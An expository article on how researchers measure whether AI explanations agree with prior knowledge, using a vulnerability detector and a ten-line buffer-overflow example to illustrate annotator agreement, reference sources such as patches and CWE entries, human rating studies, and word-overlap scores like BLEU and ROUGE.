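# Measuring whether AI explanations agree with prior knowledge

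## What it means for an explanation to agree with prior knowledge

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of these models, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce an explanation for an output, and they must then judge whether the explanation is good. One criterion is coherence, the degree to which an explanation agrees with what people already know or believe about its subject. Many papers call this plausibility.

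Software security offers a simple case. A vulnerability detector is a model that reads source code and flags the parts an attacker could exploit. A developer who is told only that a function is flagged still has to find the flaw, so some detectors come with an explanation method that points to particular lines. The explanation is coherent if a security expert who knows the flaw would point to the same lines, and measuring coherence means putting a number on that agreement.

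### Explanations and the forms they take

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. Reasoning is how the model came to a particular decision, functioning is its internal workings, and behaviour is how it operates as a whole, which an observer can study from inputs and outputs alone. The explained model is the model that the explanation is about. An explanation may cover the whole model or a single output. In 64% of the papers Nauta and colleagues reviewed that introduce a method, the method explains individual outputs.

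The form of an explanation depends on the task. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined 108 studies from 2012 to 2024 and sorted their explanations by format. Numbers were the most common at about 27%, followed by text at 23%, source code and rules at about 20% each, and visualisations at 9%.

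Numerical explanations are mostly feature attributions, which score each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a line of code) by its influence on the output. LIME, an early and popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the prediction of the model being explained for each copy, and fits a much simpler model to those predictions. The simple model shows which parts mattered for inputs close to the original. SHAP, also widely used, scores the parts of the input using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. A part that lowered the output gets a negative score.

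Some explanations select the parts that matter, such as three lines of code, without scoring them. Others attach a label, such as the type of vulnerability. Rules state conditions in if-then form. For example, one decision tree that Cao and colleagues reproduce predicts that a bug report will be reopened if the fix took more than 13.9 days and the report's last status was "Resolved Fixed". Text explanations are sentences that a program either generates or retrieves from a store of existing descriptions. All of these forms except attribution scores appear among the vulnerability detectors in the review, sometimes as competing ways to meet the same need.

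Several of the detectors "explain" a flag by predicting the type of vulnerability as a second task. A developer may learn a good deal about the code from such a label but very little about why the model flagged it, so the label probably doesn't always meet Nauta and colleagues' definition of an explanation. Its coherence can still be measured, because it can agree or disagree with what experts know.

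### A ten-line function

Suppose that a detector flags a function of ten lines as vulnerable and that an attribution method gives the lines these scores:

| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Place in the order | 6 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The scores sum to 100, so each can be read as a percentage of the total influence. The lines, from highest to lowest score, are 3, 5, 6, 2, 7, 1, 8, 10, 9 and 4.

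The same explanation can take several of the forms above, and each conversion loses information. Keeping only the order of the lines hides that line 3 has 1.5 times as much influence as line 5, while lines 9 and 10 have almost equal influence. Keeping only the three highest-scoring lines (the top-3, or in general the top-k) leaves lines 3, 5 and 6, which hold 65 of the 100 points. It no longer distinguishes line 2, with 10 points, from line 4, with 1. Measures of coherence differ partly in which of these forms they take as input.

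A score of 30 for line 3 means that, according to the attribution method, line 3 contributed most to the detector's flag. The score alone is not enough to establish whether line 3 of the code contains the flaw.

### Coherence among the twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation has several aspects and is not simply present or absent. They drew twelve properties from the conceptual literature, which they call the Co-12 because each name begins with "Co", and arranged them in three groups.

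| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanation is faithful to the explained model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well it sets this output apart from other possible ones |
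| Content | Covariate complexity | How complex its features and their interactions are |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it carries probability information, and how accurate that is |
| User | Context | Its relevance to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | Its agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs |
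| User | Controllability | How far the user can influence it |

Their fuller wording defines coherence broadly, as the extent to which an explanation is consistent with relevant background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus. Knowledge, belief and consensus can differ, and a belief can be false, so a coherence score always depends on whose views somebody recorded and how. The recorded views serve as the reference, which may be, for instance, a set of lines that experts marked or a description that a person wrote. Coherence therefore fits in the "user" group, because it relates an explanation to people.

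Correctness, which many papers call faithfulness or fidelity, compares the explanation with the model it explains. To check the correctness of the scores above, a researcher could delete line 3, run the detector again and see whether its confidence falls further than it does after deleting line 4. Repeating this line by line, in the order the explanation gives, is among the most common tests of correctness. Checking coherence requires only the ten scores and a reference, with no new run of the detector, so the result would be the same if the scores had come from somewhere else.

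Nauta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a well-known image classifier that used the snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct because it shows what the classifier used, but it scores low on coherence when compared with an outline of the animal.

The word "coherence" has two other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. The first is agreement among the parts of an explanation, which Nauta and colleagues call internal coherence and set aside. An explanation is internally incoherent if it cites a missing length check as a fault in one sentence and the length check as a strength in the next, whatever an expert thinks of the function. An internally coherent explanation can still contradict what is known about the code.

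The other use comes from Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They apply the word to the reader's mental model, the understanding a person forms after receiving an explanation. That model is coherent if further observations of the system's behaviour do not contradict it. For example, a developer who learns that line 3 drove the flag may expect the flag to disappear once line 3 is rewritten. If the flag stays, the developer has to revise the mental model. Jacovi and colleagues regard such contradictions as a normal part of explaining, with the reader revising the mental model until no more turn up. Coherence in this sense depends on how the system goes on to behave, and not directly on agreement with prior knowledge.

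### How often researchers measure it

Judging coherence informally is probably the oldest way to evaluate an explanation. The researcher shows a few examples, and readers find that they look sensible. To count how often papers went further, Nauta and colleagues searched twelve large computer-science conferences for papers from 2014 to 2020 with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. A third of these offered only such examples. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with users.

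Of the papers that measured at least one of the twelve properties, 73 measured exactly one, often coherence. Papers measured coherence and one part of completeness most often, ahead of correctness. The usual method was to compare explanations with an expected explanation drawn from domain knowledge. The review's catalogue of evaluation methods, which covers a slightly larger set of 361 papers, cites 62 papers for this comparison, more than for any other method.

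*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, counts differently, sorting proposed measures into 41 groups of similar ones. The measures come from 362 publications, collected in database searches that ended in January 2025, that proposed ways to evaluate explanations by calculation, without a user study. (VXAI is short for "evaluation of explainable AI".) Twelve groups address plausibility, the review's term for coherence. Eighteen address fidelity, its term for correctness, and three more partly address it.

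Correctness now has the most measures. The figure for plausibility needs careful interpretation, because Dembinsky and colleagues use that term more broadly than Nauta and colleagues use coherence. Their use includes, for example, the expectation that different inputs should get different explanations. Ten of the twelve groups also apply to explanations by example, which show the user a typical case or a slightly changed input that would have received a different output.

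Comparison with a recorded ground truth is the largest of the 41 groups, with 119 publications proposing some version of it, while the median group has five. Of the 119, 69 used data annotated by people and 50 used synthetic data, generated in a way that determines the right explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues count comparison with human annotations as a measure of plausibility. They count comparison with synthetic data as a measure of fidelity, provided that the construction leaves only one valid explanation. The score can be calculated the same way in both cases, but what it measures depends on where the ground truth came from.

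The two reviews show that comparison with a reference has been a standard procedure throughout, under several names. They can't be used together to establish a trend, because Nauta and colleagues counted what papers at selected conferences did, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues left out papers that merely reused an existing measure.

### Four families of measures

Software engineering studies lean further towards measuring coherence. Cao and colleagues found quantitative evaluations in 43 of the 108 studies they reviewed and sorted the measures by the Co-12 properties. Their table cites 20 different papers for coherence and eight for correctness. These are minimum figures because the table omits any measure that only one study used.

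The 20 papers fall into four families: alignment-based (five papers), classification-based (eight), ranking-based (three) and statistical tests (four). The review gives a few examples of each family but does not define them. The working definitions below fit those examples and distinguish the families.

An alignment-based measure scores how similar a whole explanation is to a reference. ("Alignment" here is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values.) The review's examples are BLEU and ROUGE-L, which compare a generated text with one written by a person, based on the words and word sequences they share. One study used ROUGE this way to judge generated descriptions of the key aspects of a vulnerability. An alignment-based measure could also compare all ten scores of the example function with an expert's scores, if the expert had also spread 100 points over the ten lines.

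A classification-based measure, such as accuracy, precision or recall, treats each part or label of an explanation as right or wrong against the reference. Precision is the share of the selected parts that the reference also marks, and recall is the share of the marked parts that the explanation selected. Attribution scores need a cutoff first, because a score of 8 points doesn't determine whether a line counts as selected. The result depends on the cutoff chosen, for instance the top three lines. Labels need no cutoff, as in the review's example of a study that reported the accuracy of predicted vulnerability types.

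A ranking-based measure scores how high an explanation ranks the parts that the reference marks as relevant. The review names measures based on the top-k and the mean reciprocal rank, which divides one by the position of the first relevant part and averages the result over many cases. These measures depend only on the order of the parts. If line 3 had 90 points instead of 30 and the other lines shared the remaining 10 in the same order, a ranking-based score would not change, but an alignment-based score might well change.

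The fourth family, statistical tests, calculates how probable the observed agreement, or a more extreme result, would be under a stated assumption such as chance. The other three families measure how much an explanation agrees with a reference. A test starts from an amount of agreement, such as an overlap, a correlation or a difference in rank, and returns a probability. A study that Cao and colleagues place in the fourth family must therefore also have had a quantity to test, which may well have come from one of the other three.

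Statistical tests are also not specific to coherence. The same table lists three papers that use them under correctness and three more under consistency. In one of the consistency studies, the researchers ran an explanation technique 100 times on each of 500 inputs and recorded how much the feature ranks changed between runs. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired measurements, to check whether two runs differed by more than chance would allow, and a separate statistic, Cliff's delta, to measure the size of the difference. The study compared runs of the technique with each other, without using experts or prior knowledge.

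## Deciding what counts as correct prior knowledge

Calculating a coherence score requires a reference, and software engineering has no agreed way to produce one. Cao and colleagues attribute the field's lack of standard measures to the absence of ground truths, and found that researchers had built about 29% of the benchmarks themselves.

A researcher can ask experts, record where people look, consult published rules, or reuse something made for another purpose, such as a security patch. These sources capture different parts of what people know, so an explanation can score well against one and badly against another.

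### Marks made by experts

The most direct method is to show experts the input and ask them to mark the parts that justify the output. The online version of the VXAI review distinguishes these marks from annotations made for other purposes. Many image datasets already contain boxes that people drew around objects, and researchers often use these boxes in place of the reasons a person would give. But a box around a dog only records where the dog is, not whether the ears or the muzzle would lead a person to call it a dog rather than a cat.

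Marks that experts make on request come closer to giving reasons, but they still leave out a lot. In the ten-line function, suppose line 3 reads a length from an incoming message and line 5 reserves 64 bytes of memory. Line 6 copies the number of bytes given by the length into that memory, and line 7 writes a closing zero right after them. No line checks the length, so an attacker who sends a large length can overwrite memory that belongs to something else.

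Annotator A marks line 3, where the unchecked length enters, and lines 6 and 7, which write too far. Annotator B marks lines 3, 5 and 6, because B considers the fixed amount of memory in line 5 part of the flaw and line 7 only a consequence. Both choices are defensible. A reader cannot tell from the marks alone why each annotator chose those lines, or whether A considered line 5 irrelevant or just less important.

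The two annotators made the same decision on 8 of the 10 lines. Both marked lines 3 and 6, and neither marked lines 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 and 10. Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two people who each marked three lines at random would also agree on many lines, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

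Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Each annotator marks 30% of the lines, so by chance both would mark a given line with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The sum is p_e = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so A and B reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

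Kappa also depends on how much of the input neither annotator marks. If the function had 90 more lines, all unmarked, raw agreement would rise to 98% and kappa to 0.66, although A and B would still disagree about the same two lines. Kappas for functions of very different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

The explanation's top three lines (3, 5 and 6) all match B's marks, and two of them match A's. From here on, A's marks are the reference for the function.

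Annotators agree much more on some subjects than on others. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports how well they agreed on which words to mark in three text datasets, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.84 for words that express the sentiment of a sentence, 0.64 for words that bear on whether a sentence is grammatical, and 0.46 for words that make a message hate speech. The paper attributes these differences to the fact that words like "excellent" express sentiment openly, while grammar involves finer judgments and hate speech more subjective ones.

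The procedures also differed, which may account for part of the gap. For sentiment and grammar, two people checked words that a language model had already selected. The hate speech figure comes from an older dataset with three annotators per message. People who check the same preselected words may well agree more than people who start from unmarked text.

### Recorded attention

Another approach is to observe people while they do the task. An eye tracker records where a person's gaze rests and for how long, which gives each word or region a graded score instead of a yes or no. In click-based versions, participants see a blurred image and click to sharpen parts of it until they can recognise the object. Neither method requires participants to put their reasons into words.

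In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) investigated whether gaze data from an ordinary webcam could replace words marked by hand. They wanted an alternative because marking words takes a long time and the annotation process often biases the result. They found that gaze data ranked explanation methods in an order comparable to that from hand-marked words.

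That result supports using gaze to choose between methods, but it is weaker support for using gaze to judge a single explanation, because two references can rank methods alike and still highlight different words. Gaze also depends on difficulty, and Brandl and colleagues suggest using it to infer how hard a task is. A developer might look longest at line 4 of the example function because its syntax is awkward, and only glance at line 3 because the missing check is obvious.

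### Rules, catalogues and patches

Security specialists have written down much of what they know. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of weakness, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier and a description. Cao and colleagues suggest that experts could build a knowledge base for explanations from sources like these, and give the US National Vulnerability Database and the security company Snyk as examples.

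A published rule has the advantage that nobody wrote it with a particular explanation in mind, but it can be too general to determine which lines belong in the reference. The rule that a program should check any length it receives from outside clearly applies to line 3 of the example, but it doesn't establish whether lines 5 and 7 should be included.

A person or program also has to assign a rule to the code, and can assign the wrong one. In *X-LocVul* (2026), a language model receives a function, and in some conditions also a suspect line and a CWE type. It then writes an explanation that includes the vulnerability's type and root cause. A check flags any explanation whose stated type differs from the CWE type. *X-LocVul* presents this check only as a way to detect contradictions, because a mismatch does not show which type is correct, and both can be wrong even when they match.

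Patches are the easiest references to obtain for code. When developers repair a vulnerability, version control records the lines they changed, and a researcher can treat those lines as the location of the flaw. This produces very large datasets, such as CVEfixes, which covers 5,365 CVE records from 1,754 projects. Cao and colleagues often found Big-Vul, another dataset built from security fixes, in studies of explainable vulnerability detection, which used it to check both the flagged statements and the predicted vulnerability types.

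*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of vulnerability datasets, ranks a patch above an unsupported label but below a runnable demonstration as evidence of where a vulnerability is. A patch shows where a developer thought a fix was needed, but not every changed line necessarily matters for security, because developers often tidy up nearby code in the same patch. The CVEfixes dataset labels every function changed by a fix as vulnerable, though its creators acknowledge that this assumption is wrong.

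Developers may also repair a fault somewhere other than where it arose. One developer might fix the flaw in the example function by changing line 5 so that the amount of memory grows with the length. The reference would then consist of line 5 alone, which A did not mark. Another might fix the same flaw by inserting a length check between lines 3 and 4. That patch changes none of the ten existing lines, so the researcher would have to mark a neighbouring line or leave the function out. A third might fix it by rejecting long messages in a function that calls this one, and the patch would then include none of the ten lines.

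The same problem arises in automated repair. *ContraFix* (2026) attributes some failed repairs to not finding the root cause, and recommends examining the point where a program first enters an invalid state, not only the point where it crashes. Other repairs passed the test for the vulnerability but were incomplete, because related functions mishandled the same data in the same way. A reference derived from a patch would be too narrow if the patch were incomplete in this way, and too broad if the patch included a lot of code cleanup.

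Researchers can reduce these problems by combining several records. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gives a language model the CVE description, the CWE type, the changed lines and the developer's message about the change in a single prompt, and asks whether a detector's stated reason matches the cause these records describe. The description can then supply a cause that the changed lines leave out, but the verdict depends on the model's reading of the records. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* identifies this as a wider problem, since there is plenty of data on reasoning about vulnerabilities but little of it has ground truth that did not come from a model.

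Catalogued patches may not be typical either, so a reference that covers only catalogued flaws could be unrepresentative. According to the same review, detectors trained on patches linked to the National Vulnerability Database lost up to 90% of their F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on security patches from outside it.

### Rating explanations after seeing them

The sources above all fix the reference before anyone looks at an explanation. An alternative is to show people the explanation and ask how well it fits what they know. Raters can then accept a good reason they would not have thought of themselves, and can rate heatmaps and sentences on the same scale. Annotator A, for instance, might find lines 3, 5 and 6 just as convincing as lines 3, 6 and 7.

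But A might also be convinced by a bad explanation. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a language model's rationales changed how plausible people rated answers to common-sense questions. The evidence is indirect because participants rated answers, not explanations, but it suggests that a fluent argument can shift the standard by which people judge it. Dembinsky and colleagues add that confirmation bias is a particular risk when a system's developers do the rating.

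Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected a large set of ratings in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. Their dataset, PASTA, contains 1,000 images from four existing collections and explanations from 20 methods. Fourteen of the methods produce heatmaps, which colour each region of the image by its influence on the classifier's output, and the other six list concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Applying the methods to different image classifiers gave 46 possible explanations for each image, and annotators rated about 21 of them.

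Five people rated each of the 21,100 explanations on six questions, using a five-point scale, for a total of 633,000 ratings. The 24 annotators first received training on the methods and the rating scale, and the researchers held weekly meetings to clear up confusion. The first question measures coherence almost directly, because it asks whether the explanation is consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class. The last two questions concern how much an explanation changes when the image does.

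Kazmierczak and colleagues used the ratings to build an automatic substitute for the annotators, the PASTA-score. An existing model that handles both images and text converts each explanation into a list of numbers, and a small network is trained to predict the most common of the five ratings from those numbers. They tested the score on images and explanation methods absent from its training data. The table gives results for one version of the score. Kappa is weighted to penalise large differences between ratings more than small ones.

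| Question | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Kappa, PASTA-score and most common rating | Kappa, one annotator and most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the annotator's own explanation | 2.83 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Trustworthy overall | 2.82 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Easy to understand | 3.46 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Understandable to people of any background | 3.44 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

On average, annotators found the explanations easier to understand than to agree with. The automatic score predicts their coherence ratings moderately well and their clarity ratings poorly. The gap between the score and the annotators is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because each annotator's own rating is one of the five that determine the most common rating, which raises the figures in the last column.

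The coherence ratings also depended on the classifier. FullGrad, one of the heatmap methods, averaged 3.50 on the first question with one classifier and 2.28 with another. A rating therefore applies to a method used with a particular classifier and is weak evidence about the method in general.

Ratings on the first question were almost unrelated to correctness. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured correctness in four ways, by altering parts of the image and recording how the classifier's confidence changed. The linear correlations between these measures and the ratings were between 0.03 and 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that the ratings and the correctness measures complement each other.

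The study also had fifteen annotators describe in words what would lead them to classify an image as the model did, and draw boxes around the relevant parts, before rating the explanations. For explanations that list concepts, ratings were slightly higher when the list resembled the annotator's own description. For heatmaps, ratings showed no such relationship with the amount of influence inside the annotator's box, but showed some relationship with the amount outside it. A researcher who scored heatmaps against the boxes could therefore reach different conclusions from one who asked the same people for ratings.

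Two further results are reasons for caution about using the automatic score as a reference. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared it with an earlier benchmark on three heatmap methods. Both ranked the same method last but put the other two in opposite orders, with a difference of only 0.04 points in the PASTA-score. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe these rankings as consistent. In another experiment, they adjusted an explanation method to maximise the score alone, and the resulting heatmaps highlighted spurious regions and omitted others. If an explanation has been tuned to match a reference, its score against that reference is no longer independent evidence that the two agree.

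### Agreement between explanation methods

When no human reference exists, some researchers compare explanation methods with each other. They reason that if several methods highlight the same parts of the input, those parts probably matter. This counts as coherence only in the sense of agreement with a consensus among algorithms.

In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) used this approach on models that classify time series, which are measurements recorded over time. They applied up to five attribution methods to nine models and three datasets, covering welding, machine tools and heartbeats. For each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between the methods' scores, which measures how nearly two lists of scores point in the same direction when treated as arrows. A value of 1 means that the scores are proportional.

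They also tested correctness by disturbing the parts that each method ranked highest and checking whether the model's performance fell further than when random parts were disturbed. On the machine-tool data, agreement between methods was 0.84 for a simple model called DLinear and 0.83 for a transformer (a type of neural network). Although the methods largely agreed, disturbing the parts they ranked highest reduced neither model's performance more than disturbing random parts did.

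One possible reason is that the models were ignoring the input, in which case no part of it mattered to their predictions and an explanation could not identify one that did. About 96% of the machine-tool examples belong to one class, and a model that always chose that class would get an average F1 score of 0.49 over the two classes. Both models had exactly that score when the researchers disturbed random parts of the input.

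High agreement did not go with high correctness on the welding data either. The largest effect of any method was 0.25, for a model with an agreement of 0.69. For the model with the highest agreement, 0.88, the largest effect was only 0.10.

Cosine similarity is part of the problem, because when all scores are positive it can be high even for explanations with little in common. The scores for the example function have a cosine similarity of 0.75 with an explanation that gives each of the ten lines 10 points and so singles out none of them.

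Explanation methods are also not independent of each other. Several rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so a misleading gradient affects them all. Others blank out parts of the input, and can fail together because the model never learned to handle such inputs. Some image methods mostly trace outlines, much as a simple edge detector does without any trained model, so two of them would agree closely about almost any picture. Hahn and colleagues treat high agreement as grounds for more confidence, but note that disagreement need not be bad, because different methods may capture different aspects of a model. Their machine-tool results are a good reason to require a test of correctness before treating agreement as grounds for confidence.

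### Disputed, incomplete and outdated knowledge

Experts may disagree about a particular case. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives two examples from hate speech detection, in which annotators rated how plausible a list of words was as an explanation of a classification. In one, 80% of the annotators gave the list a 4 and the rest gave it a 3. In the other, where the hateful meaning was only implied, 40% gave the list a 4 and the rest were split equally between 3, 2 and 1. Some annotators found the second list convincing and others did not, but its average of 2.8 could be misread as a shared view that it was moderately plausible.

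People can also agree on a conclusion for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied cases in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained their choice. It tentatively suggests that agreement on the type of reasoning reflects how similar the explanations are in meaning better than agreement on the answer does. A researcher who uses only one annotator's explanation as the reference will therefore mark down others that support the same answer equally well.

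People want different things from an explanation depending on their purpose. A developer repairing the example function may be most interested in line 5, while a security analyst tracing an attack would look first at line 3. Dembinsky and colleagues note that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background.

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) draw on psychological studies which found that many people in Western, individualist countries give significantly different explanations from many people elsewhere. They reviewed over 200 user studies of explainable AI. Most had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general.

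All 24 PASTA annotators lived in India and were between 19 and 37 years old, so recruiting outside the West can still produce ratings that reflect one group. How much this matters probably depends on the subject. An annotator's country doesn't change whether a copy operation writes past the end of a buffer, but it may affect which part of the code they think best explains the flaw.

Knowledge is also incomplete and goes out of date. A function that every expert considered safe last year may have a CVE entry today. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on training language models to find vulnerabilities, notes in its grading instructions that a record can only show that code lacks one particular known vulnerability, and that the code may contain others. When a model's explanation disagrees with prior knowledge, the model may have found something true that no expert has noticed. DFKI cites studies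 in which models identified valid reasons beyond those people had given.

Suppose line 2 of the example, with its 10 points, contained a second, undiscovered flaw. Neither A nor B marked it, so any influence the explanation assigns to it counts as disagreement. The score would be the same if line 2 were harmless and the detector were mistaken. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault, and the reference could also be at fault.

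### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to collect several references and report a score for each. The top three lines of the example match two of A's three marks and all three of B's, and reporting both scores shows how much the result depends on the annotator. Researchers who want a single number can average the scores, which gives five sixths, or take the higher one, which gives a perfect score. The second rule becomes easier to satisfy with each added annotator, because an eccentric explanation only has to match one of them. Adding annotators also helps little if they all learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook.

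Graded labels keep some of the annotators' disagreement in the reference. Lines 3 and 6, which both annotators marked, could get a weight of 1, lines 5 and 7 a weight of 0.5, and the other six lines 0. An explanation that omits line 7 then loses less than one that omits line 3. But a weight of 0.5 could mean either that half of the experts consider the line essential or that all of them consider it somewhat relevant. To distinguish these, a researcher has to ask each annotator for a graded mark, which takes longer and introduces differences in how people use the scale.

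Readers can judge how reliable the reference annotations are if a paper reports annotator agreement. If experts agree with each other only at a kappa of 0.52, a modest match between an explanation and one expert's annotations does not prove that the explanation is poor. To interpret the kappa, readers also need to know how the annotations were made, including whether the annotators started with an unmarked input and how much of it they typically left unmarked. Even high agreement does not show that the annotations are correct, because experts can make the same mistake.

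Adjudication replaces the separate judgments with one. A third expert may decide the disputed lines, or the annotators may discuss them until they agree. If A and B had talked, they might have settled on lines 3, 5, 6 and 7. Discussion helps catch slips, such as a line that one annotator overlooked. It works less well for real differences of opinion, because the result may depend on who argues more forcefully, and the published reference usually doesn't show that anyone disagreed. Voting has similar drawbacks. Kazmierczak and colleagues chose the most common of the five ratings because annotators often failed to reach a consensus, but when two annotators choose 2, two choose 4 and one chooses 3, no single rating is the most common.

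When prior knowledge is incomplete, a researcher can add a third verdict to "correct" and "incorrect". *From SFT to RL* grades an analysis of patched code as "unknown" if it reports a different vulnerability from the recorded one. A flaw of the same type in another location counts as different. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* instead accepts a stated reason for patched code as correct as long as it doesn't repeat the vulnerability that the patch removed. The same false alarm about a new flaw would therefore be "unknown" under one procedure and "correct" under the other. Only an expert who examines the code can resolve such cases, which is the work researchers hoped to avoid by using existing records.

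Some researchers also restrict the comparison to cases where the model's prediction is correct and confident, a recommendation that DFKI passes on. This avoids having to decide, for instance, which lines should explain a flag on a function that has no flaw. But it also excludes the model's mistakes, where a developer may need an explanation most. Even when a prediction is correct, the model may have used different evidence from the experts, as did the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

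## Scoring the similarity between an explanation and a reference

The most direct way to measure coherence is to score how similar the whole explanation is to the reference. If both are texts, a program can count the words they share, compare numerical summaries of their meaning, or have a language model compare their content. If the explanation is a set of attribution scores, the program can add up the scores of the lines that experts marked.

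### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE both count the words that two texts share. Researchers developed BLEU to compare machine translations with human ones, and ROUGE to compare automatic summaries with human ones.

BLEU is based on precision, the share of the explanation that also occurs in the reference. A program calculates this share for single words and for sequences of two, three and four neighbouring words, and combines the results:

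BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share for single words, p₂ the share for two-word sequences, and so on. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating it more often doesn't raise the score. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the explanation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the explanation. Without this penalty, an explanation of one or two words that also occur in the reference could get a perfect score.

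Short texts often have no four-word sequence in common, which makes p₄ and therefore the whole product zero. *Explaining Software Bugs Leveraging Code Structures in Neural Machine Translation* (Mahbub, Shuvo and Rahman, 2022) avoided this problem with add-one smoothing. The usual form adds one to both the number of matches and the number of sequences, for sequences of two words or more.

Suppose the reference for the ten-line function is "missing bounds check lets input overflow the buffer", and a model explains its flag with "missing null check lets input crash the program". The explanation is wrong because a null check tests whether a value exists, while the flaw is that the code doesn't limit the input's length. But the explanation shares five of its eight words with the reference, so p₁ is 5/8. Two of its seven two-word sequences match, which gives 3/8 after smoothing. One of its six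 three-word sequences matches (2/7 after smoothing), and none of its five four-word sequences does (1/6). The texts are equally long, so there is no length penalty, and BLEU is 0.33.

ROUGE-1 uses only single words, but it takes account of what the explanation leaves out as well as what it adds:

recall = shared words / words in the reference

precision = shared words / words in the explanation

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

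For the wrong explanation, recall and precision are both 5/8, so F1 is 0.625. ROUGE-L uses the same formulas but replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Here that series is "missing", "check", "lets", "input", "the", so ROUGE-L is also 0.625.

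The explanation "the copy length is never validated so data can be written past the array" is correct, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the". Its precision is 1/14, recall is 1/8 and F1 is 0.09. The table adds two more correct explanations.

| Explanation | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing null check lets input crash the program | No | 0.33 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
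| the copy length is never validated so data can be written past the array | Yes | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| missing bounds check | Yes, but brief | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| missing check lets the input buffer overflow bounds | Yes | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.625 |

The wrong explanation has the highest BLEU score of the four. Only the last explanation, which rearranges the words of the reference, scores higher on ROUGE-1, and none scores higher on ROUGE-L. All three measures give each word the same importance, but the five words that the wrong explanation shares with the reference would fit a sentence about almost any missing check, and the three words that differ contain the diagnosis.

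Two common remedies don't help much. Removing very frequent words such as "the" before counting lowers the wrong explanation's ROUGE-1 score to 0.57, but it also lowers the correct paraphrase's score to zero. Collecting several differently worded references and taking the best match would raise the paraphrase's score, but it could not lower the wrong explanation's score below 0.625.

High word overlap shows that an explanation uses the same words as the reference. This is reasonable evidence of agreement when there are few ways to express the right answer, as with the name of a vulnerability type. For full sentences, a low score may only mean that the explanation uses different words.

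### Commit messages and vulnerability records as references

Mahbub and colleagues built Bugsplainer, a model that takes faulty Python code and the numbers of the lines to explain, and writes a sentence about the bug. They used the commit message, the note a developer writes when saving a code change, as the reference. They collected about 150,000 bug fixes from GitHub by searching for commit messages that contained "fix" or "solve".

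Bugsplainer scored 33.15 out of 100 on BLEU, and 22% of its explanations matched the developer's message exactly. Mahbub and colleagues cite the documentation for Google's translation service, which rates translations with such a score as understandable to good. The wrong explanation of the buffer overflow would get nearly the same score. A scale for translations may also be a poor guide to explanations, because a translator has to convey a given sentence, while a developer explaining a bug can choose what to mention.

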